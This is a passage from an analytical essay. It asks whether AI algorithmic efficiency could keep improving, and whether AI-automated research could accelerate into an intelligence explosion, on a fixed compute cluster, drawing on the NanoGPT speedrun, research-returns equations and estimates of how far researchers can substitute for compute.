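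Most of the yearly rates in the previous section describe how much less compute developers need than they would have needed with an earlier year's methods. On a cluster of fixed size, the useful comparison is with the best method already running on it, at the amount of compute that method uses. A high rate relative to a 2012 design doesn't guarantee any improvement over today's software.

However, a scale-dependent invention can also be very useful at a fixed scale. The team estimates that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels. If the supply of chips had stopped growing that year, switching to transformers would still have been well worth it, but developers would have missed the later growth in the gain from 77 times to well over 1,000.

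Progress on fixed chips would therefore probably be less smooth. The MIT results suggest that most inventions bring small gains and that a few, such as the transformer, bring very large ones. While compute is growing, one large invention can produce what looks like steady improvement for years. On a fixed cluster, developers get its whole benefit when they adopt it and then have to wait for the next one. They may also overlook the next one, because such a method can look unimpressive in a small test. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and more than a hundredfold at 10²³.

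### Two equations for a cluster that stops growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the disagreement as two equations. The first is the conventional assumption:

C = A · T

C is AI capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling T, at any scale. The second equation is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence:

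C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, better algorithms help as much as they do in the first equation. Once A exceeds T, the algorithms are too advanced for the hardware, and improving them further has no effect.

Suppose that training compute is fixed at 100 units and algorithmic efficiency starts at 25 and doubles every year.

| Year | A | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
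|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Under the first equation, capability keeps doubling on the same chips, as it should if the efficiency reply is right. Under the second, it stops growing at T², or 10,000, and only new hardware can raise it further. If the developer doubled the cluster to 200 units in year 4, capability would immediately jump to 40,000, because the algorithms needed to use the extra chips would already exist.

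The two columns are identical for the first three rows, so someone who had watched this cluster only until year 2 couldn't tell which equation applied. Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from early data poses the same problem.

If the second equation holds, the usual measure of efficiency, which is the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, can also be misleading. Suppose that A is far above T, nobody is inventing anything, and compute grows fourfold every year. Capability then equals T², so dividing it by compute, T, leaves T. Researchers would report that algorithms were becoming four times as efficient every year, and this apparent growth would end as soon as the company stopped buying chips.

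Cunningham and colleagues think the MIT results conclusively rule out the first equation. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, although the size of the effect at large scale is uncertain. But the results don't support the pure form of the second equation either. A mixture-of-experts design or a better way of rescaling a layer's numbers still helps when compute stays the same. The truth is probably between the two equations, with some improvements continuing on a fixed number of chips and others requiring more.

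### Would researchers look for different methods?

Those who expect efficiency gains to continue could reply, as the same paper suggests, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. A company that plans to use ten times as many chips next year has little reason to spend time on a method that helps only small training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers have had little reason to look for methods that need much more compute than anyone has, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers would look for different methods, and so would an AI system whose task was to improve itself on a fixed set of chips. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research depends on which resources are scarce or abundant. University laboratories, which can't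 afford large training runs, already work this way to some extent.

On this view, past progress at small scale understates what is possible on fixed hardware, because most of the effort went elsewhere. A weakness in the MIT study gives the argument some support. The team tested inventions that had become important as the industry scaled up. Developers would have dropped any inventions that helped only small models, so the study would have missed them.

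But the argument shows only that researchers would look for such methods, and they might not find many. In the example of human population, land was scarce for thousands of years, which gave farmers a strong reason to use it better, but progress was slow for most of that time. To judge the argument, we need cases where people have tried to improve AI training without additional compute.

### Retraining GPT-2 on the same chips

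The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is close to such a case. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. The model can use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Because the chips, the text and the target stay the same, a faster time has to come from better methods or faster code.

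Hans Gundlach, lead author of the MIT paper, analysed the contest's records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). Almost all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Faster code, including better use of the chips' peak speed, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. The most important changes were to the design of the model. Most new records beat the previous one modestly.

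He finds that the best entries need about 30 times fewer operations than the original GPT-2 design, an average efficiency gain of about 1.6x per year from 2019 to 2026. He relied on AI models to estimate the number of operations and classify the improvements, but checked a sample of the classifications himself.

Cunningham and colleagues give a much higher figure. In a footnote, they say algorithmic progress cut the time it takes to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They don't give a source or explain what the figure includes. Gundlach's analysis lets us estimate how much each kind of improvement might have contributed.

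| Kind of improvement since 2019 | Rough factor | Could it continue on fixed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations, with the same text and model size | 30 | Yes, if people keep finding better methods |
| Better text and better use of it | 10 | Partly |
| Faster code | 2.25 | Only until chips run near peak speed |
| More computation per dollar from newer chips | 10 | No |

The last two rows come from the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Training it cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672, around 70 times less. Newer chips account for a factor of about 10. Karpathy's version also needed about a third as many operations, because he used better text and did not repeat it many times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to faster code, but warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by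 a factor of four.

The tenfold gain from data applies to the smallest GPT-2. A newly trained version matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens instead of around 100 billion. Much of this gain came from avoiding repetition and choosing a better amount of text. Gundlach thinks better text alone accounted for a factor of only 2 to 4. The new text may also suit HellaSwag particularly well, in which case the gain would be smaller on other tests.

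Without hardware, the factors multiply to 30 × 10 × 2.25, or 675. This is close to 700, which suggests that the figure in the footnote includes methods, data and code but not newer chips, although the match could be a coincidence. If the 700 did include a tenfold gain from hardware, only a factor of 70 would remain for everything else. Either way, the evidence supports about a 30-fold reduction in the computation needed from better methods alone, not a 700-fold one.

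### Whether the two results conflict

The speedrun's 700-fold gain on a model as small as GPT-2 is mostly consistent with the MIT finding that small-scale gains were below 100-fold, because the two figures measure different things. The MIT experiments hold the training text fixed and count operations, so faster code doesn't affect their results. The comparable figure from the speedrun is therefore 30-fold.

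The scales also differ. The MIT team measured its factor of 7.9 on models that use about 10¹⁵ FLOP, while reproducing the smallest GPT-2 takes several thousand times as much. For models that use about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the team's results imply a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 1.58 a year. The speedrun's figure is 1.6, a match that Gundlach himself calls suspiciously close.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different inventions. The MIT figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the MIT results imply a 2.85-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year. The speedrun's average rate would give a 6.8-fold gain over four years.

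Gundlach suggests that the remaining disagreement arises because contestants have tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark, some of these methods don't work on larger models, and the MIT study probably missed some inventions. Another possible explanation is that progress sped up after 2023. If small-scale efficiency rose only 2.85-fold up to then, the other tenfold gain must have come in the next three years, at more than 2 times a year. The contest began in the middle of that period, so competition at a fixed scale may have caused the faster progress. That would fit the argument about directed research, but the available figures can't show when contestants' improvements were first invented.

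The contest gives that argument some further support. Its gains are slightly larger for small models than for large ones, the opposite of the pattern in the MIT study. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the improvements are unlikely to work at larger scales. That is a serious drawback for a company that plans to grow, but a cluster that will never grow needs only improvements that work at its own scale.

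Nobody has run a similar contest at the scale of a leading model. The improvements seem to carry over from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion with only slightly smaller gains, but even the larger size is tiny by current standards. The contestants could also borrow ideas from companies whose compute was growing, so the contest doesn't show how many improvements a whole industry would find if its compute were fixed.

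With those reservations, the speedrun offers the most direct estimate of progress at a fixed scale. A gain of 1.6 times a year would make a fixed cluster about 10 times as efficient after five years. Including better use of data raises Gundlach's estimate to about 2.2 times a year, or 50 times after five years. Both five-year gains are far below the 100,000 times implied by Ho's best guess for the industry as a whole, though the higher one is within roughly a factor of two of Tadepalli's estimate. Both estimates come from years when the number of people working on AI was growing quickly, so even the lower rate might not continue if the number of researchers stayed constant.

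## Checking whether each gain pays for the next

If the numbers of chips and human researchers both stop growing, further efficiency gains will increasingly have to come from AI systems that do research themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, writing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, treated this as a question about returns on investment, namely whether an AI system that works on improving itself gains enough ability to make the next improvement.

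Good's intelligence explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Economists have seen this happen in several fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, with similar patterns in farming and medicine.

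### An equation for research that gets harder

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this in 1995. Applied to algorithmic efficiency, it is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

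growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research input rises. A team of fixed size that doubles efficiency in six months will need a year for the next doubling and two years for the one after that.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, is then the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Computer chips show that r can be high even when ideas get much harder to find. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was roughly 5.

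### Three outcomes on a fixed cluster

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and growth slows as efficiency rises. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and growth accelerates, even with no added chips or researchers. Here r plays the same role as Cohen's c did for populations, but it is measured in doublings rather than units.

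Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this factor is 2^(1−r). The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 4 years | 15 years | 136 years |
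| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |

If r is 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 32 months. If r is 0.7, the AI systems keep improving themselves forever, but each improvement takes longer than the last. Good's argument doesn't account for this second case, in which machines design better machines but no explosion follows.

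The three paths separate slowly. The second doubling takes 7.4, 6 or 4.9 months, depending on the path, and no current measurement of efficiency is precise enough to tell these apart.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, and β affects how sharply. If r is 1.3 but β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the total time is about five years instead of 32 months.

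The equation ignores the ceiling set by the best possible program, and it also has no limit on how much research can happen at once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Jones wrote his equation for whole economies, where research input grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research input many times within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under those conditions.

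The assumption that R is proportional to A holds for inference efficiency but is uncertain for training efficiency. If a model needs half as much compute to run, twice as many copies can run on the same hardware. Better training efficiency instead produces a smarter model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given increase in intelligence is equivalent to.

### Estimating the returns to research

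The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows each year. If efficiency triples every year (a rate of 1.10) while research input doubles (0.69), r is about 1.6. The calculation is exact only when both have grown at steady rates.

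*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with statistical methods that use the whole history of a field. One example is Stockfish, a chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Chess ratings make its progress unusually easy to measure. For language models, researchers have only an average rate of efficiency growth, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady.

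| Estimate | Field | Method | r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | Statistical fit to efficiency over time | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | Average efficiency growth, with published papers as research input | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | Average efficiency growth, with published papers as research input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
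| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | Efficiency doubling times and growth of research input | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | Estimate based on past efficiency gains | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Most of the central estimates support this, but the lowest comes from chess, which has the best data. However, chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

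The largest uncertainty is what to count as research input. For language models, Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on staff and compute at OpenAI since late 2022. By this measure, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96 instead of 1.89.

Both measures leave out a lot. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which owe much to research on images. The count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research, and including it would raise r, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

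Figures collected by Tadepalli show how large this effect can be. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. If research input also includes compute for experiments, it grew by 1.15, and r falls to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, or 0.21, which would make r about 4.4. The same estimate of progress is therefore consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which research inputs are counted.

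Better statistics may not resolve this. According to Erdil and colleagues, researchers often can't find a measure of research input that explains progress better than a model in which input has no effect. Input and efficiency have both grown fairly smoothly, and two smooth upward trends contain little information about how one responds to the other, so this finding doesn't mean that research is useless.

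### Fifteen percent per index point

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so r alone doesn't determine whether progress would accelerate today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other quantities: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips or human researchers. Once AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the other two quantities multiply to 1, so r itself must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

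They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. With r at 1, efficiency doubles again only if research effort doubles, so for one doubling to lead to the next, the 4.5 points it adds must be enough to double research effort. That requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

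Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which brings the product of the three quantities to about 0.56. Reaching 15% per point would have required productivity to rise almost twelvefold.

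Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs inputs that AI doesn't speed up.

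The survey also appeared in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the index score don't describe quite the same system.

These problems suggest that the true average is below 9%, but the effect could still have increased recently. If the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by only 10%, the other 8 must have raised it 3.6-fold to make the total increase fourfold. That would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

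Other evidence also suggests that AI is doing more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This could mean AI research labour has become much more valuable, but it also means research input is now growing faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. Unless efficiency growth has sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

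A METR experiment from July 2026 used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure the returns to AI research more directly. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result for agents comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. Still, it suggests that running more copies of the same AI system can quickly exhaust the easy improvements, which would make AI a worse substitute for human researchers than is assumed in the simple model.

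Even if the product exceeded 1, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it infinitely efficient would reduce the total to 1 unit, so training would be only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up while AI improves the first process, then stalls unless AI can also improve the second, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

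### Why both conditions must hold

Tadepalli applies similar reasoning to research tasks. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates what he calls capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

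The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0, research needs the tasks in fixed proportions.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and AI can do 90% of the tasks. If AI labour becomes unlimited, all 100 people can work on the remaining 10%. At σ = 0, the company then does as much research as 1,000 people would without AI. It can't do more, however efficient its AI becomes, until AI can do some of the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit rises to the equivalent of almost 37,000 people. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, research effort approaches this limit while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

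Now suppose capability improves but efficiency doesn't. The same company has enough chips to run the equivalent of 50 researchers. However many tasks AI learns, total research effort can't exceed that of 150 people. Each new task AI takes on spreads the same chips more thinly.

Progress therefore accelerates only if both limits rise fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, measured per doubling of cumulative research input. The efficiency return is the number of times AI efficiency doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. Both returns must exceed 1 because the lower limit eventually determines the pace.

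### Returns of 1.07 and 3.45

The growth rates above give an efficiency return of 1.07, which means that doubling research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency would only have to double to keep progress exponential.

Nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has divided its own work on AI models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead estimates the growth in capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and he uses METR's timed tasks to estimate how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

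Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, partly because of extra training compute. Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth to software. On that estimate, doubling research input shrinks the human-only share of the work about 2.5-fold. With σ at 0.61, this raises the limit on research about 11-fold, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

That return looks well above 1, but the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks depends on only 15 timed tasks that took people more than four hours. Either including all tasks longer than one hour or setting σ to 0 would reduce the return to about 1.4, and doing both would reduce it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike ordinary research, and a system still fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon.

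To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values and repeated the calculation 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The median capability return is 2.01, well below the 3.45 from his preferred values, largely because he also allows for much lower values of σ.

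Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence, and it takes his model as given. The model assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient at that task. Both features could make the model too pessimistic about acceleration.

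He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, since its return was lower in 80% of draws. On the fixed cluster, AI systems may therefore learn to do more kinds of research but be too few to speed it up.

### A disputed growth rate behind both results

The two calibrations are compatible, because the feedback could be too weak today and still become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback so far, while AI still does only part of the work, and find that AI progress is not accelerating on its own. Tadepalli considers whether the feedback would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, and finds that it is about equally likely to meet or miss the conditions.

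Both calculations depend heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The next table repeats both calculations with different rates of efficiency growth and the other inputs unchanged.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Tadepalli's efficiency return | Extra research effort needed per index point |
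|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | NanoGPT speedrun, better methods only | 0.55 | 36% |
| 2.2 | NanoGPT speedrun, with better use of data | 0.92 | 21% |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 1.07 | 18% |
| 3 | The rate that Cunningham and colleagues use | 1.28 | 15% |
| 10 | Ho's best guess for the industry | 2.68 | 7% |

The efficiency return crosses 1 at a gain of about 2.4 a year, which is in the middle of the published estimates. At Ho's rate, even the 9% per point from Anthropic's survey would be enough for acceleration.

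The speedrun rates come from a fixed set of chips, as the question requires, and both give a return below 1, so acceleration on a frozen cluster looks less likely than the 49% suggests. But the rates measure the training of one small model, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers. Dividing the rates by staff growth at large companies is also questionable, because most of the contestants didn't work at those companies.

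If a freeze left only the gains that don't depend on scale, the return would be much lower. In the MIT experiments, these gains came to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, which gives a return of about 0.1. Tadepalli includes this rate in his pooled estimate but gives it only a sixth of the total weight.

The growth rates also come from different periods. Tadepalli pools efficiency gains from April 2024 to November 2025 with others going back to 2012, then divides them by staff growth since late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues combine an efficiency estimate for 2012 to 2023 with mostly later figures for research input. If AI companies hired more slowly before ChatGPT, dividing older efficiency gains by recent staff growth makes the returns look too low. Neither calculation fully counts the recent growth in AI research labour as research input, which makes the returns look too high.

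Some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on more chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if progress also needs experiments whose compute requirements don't fall. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well extra research labour can replace that compute.

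## Checking whether research itself runs short of compute

Better software can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but finding it takes chips too. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it. Most ideas fail, and an idea that works on a small model may not work on a large one, so testing can use a lot of compute. If progress depends on how many experiments a fixed cluster can run, adding AI researchers may not speed up progress much.

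### How far researchers can replace compute

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli used σ for how easily one research task can replace another, but here it measures how easily researchers can replace compute. Economists often use the following formula, which in this version gives the two inputs equal weight:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. If K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1.

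With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If compute stays at 1 and labour rises tenfold, F is 2/1.1, or about 1.8. Adding more labour can only shrink 1/L towards zero, so F can never exceed 2. With σ = 2, the formula becomes F = (½√K + ½√L)², and the same tenfold rise in labour gives 4.3 times the research effort. At σ = 1 the formula above is undefined, and economists use F = √(K × L) instead.

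| Research labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a value equivalent to σ = 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A shortage of compute could therefore still allow a dramatic acceleration before it limits research.

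The condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, need only exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

If σ is exactly 1, the result depends on how much of the research budget goes to compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that leading companies spend about two thirds of it on compute. Increasing labour alone then has only a third of the effect of increasing labour and compute together, so r would have to exceed 3 rather than 1. Their highest central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, which would be equivalent to only 0.63 against the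 original threshold of 1.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024.

A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on σ:

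ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while a company with σ = 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much. Whitfill and Wu collected wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental prices. They estimated σ as the slope of the line relating compute per researcher to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

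This gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

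An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and leading models need 100 times as much compute to train. A company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per researcher. If we measure raw compute, a tenfold change in relative prices has produced a hundredfold change in the mix of inputs, so σ is 2. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company runs the same number per researcher as before, so σ is 0 if we measure experiments instead.

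Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of leading models should not change the estimate. Doing so changes the estimate drastically.

The data are also weak. There are fewer than 30 observations, each for one company in one year, and none measures research compute directly. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Both estimates of σ would be unaffected if the true ratio were different but constant, but could be wrong if it changed over time. The experiment-based estimate is especially doubtful, because a constant ratio means that the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes.

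In their checks, the experiment-based estimate stays close to zero or below it. The raw-compute estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but the drop to 0.89 crosses the threshold of 1. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 300 times the present level.

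Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026.

### How much compute research uses

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, which Epoch AI defines broadly to include tests at different scales, basic research, the production of synthetic training data and trial runs that prepare for a final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

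These figures are hard to reconcile with the ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data, which implies that research took only a quarter of OpenAI's combined compute for research and training. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. Either way, the spending shows how much compute companies chose to use for research, which could be more than they needed. A company with plenty of chips can run experiments even when it expects to learn little from them.

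In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, looked at individual inventions instead. He listed 36 methods that developers used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of these inventions took surprisingly little compute. The experiments for the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a cluster of 1,000 modern chips running at 20% of peak speed could perform in under four minutes. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so could be checked without full training runs. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if researchers had never had more than eight H100 chips, or if no project could have used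 more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so his totals leave out a lot, including failed ideas, most later tests on large models, and methods that companies kept secret.

Compute per invention has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding the nine inventions that needed almost none, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If compute per invention kept growing at that rate until 2028, a typical project would use 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take the 1,000-chip cluster 58 days, so it could complete about six projects a year if it did nothing else.

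But the trend comes from years when compute was growing. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Barnett expects scarcity to change what researchers look for, and he adds that they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. His figures show that researchers could have made many past inventions on a small cluster, but not how many of the remaining ones they could find that way.

### AI agents with plenty of compute

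METR (2026) gave the AI agents in its NanoGPT speedrun experiment generous compute. Six AI models each started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the AI model itself.

To estimate what the same progress costs when people do it, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the contest's 82 records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind the other records, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly the $2,500 mentioned earlier. The true cost may be much higher, because one of the two contestants also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

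METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would make the same progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

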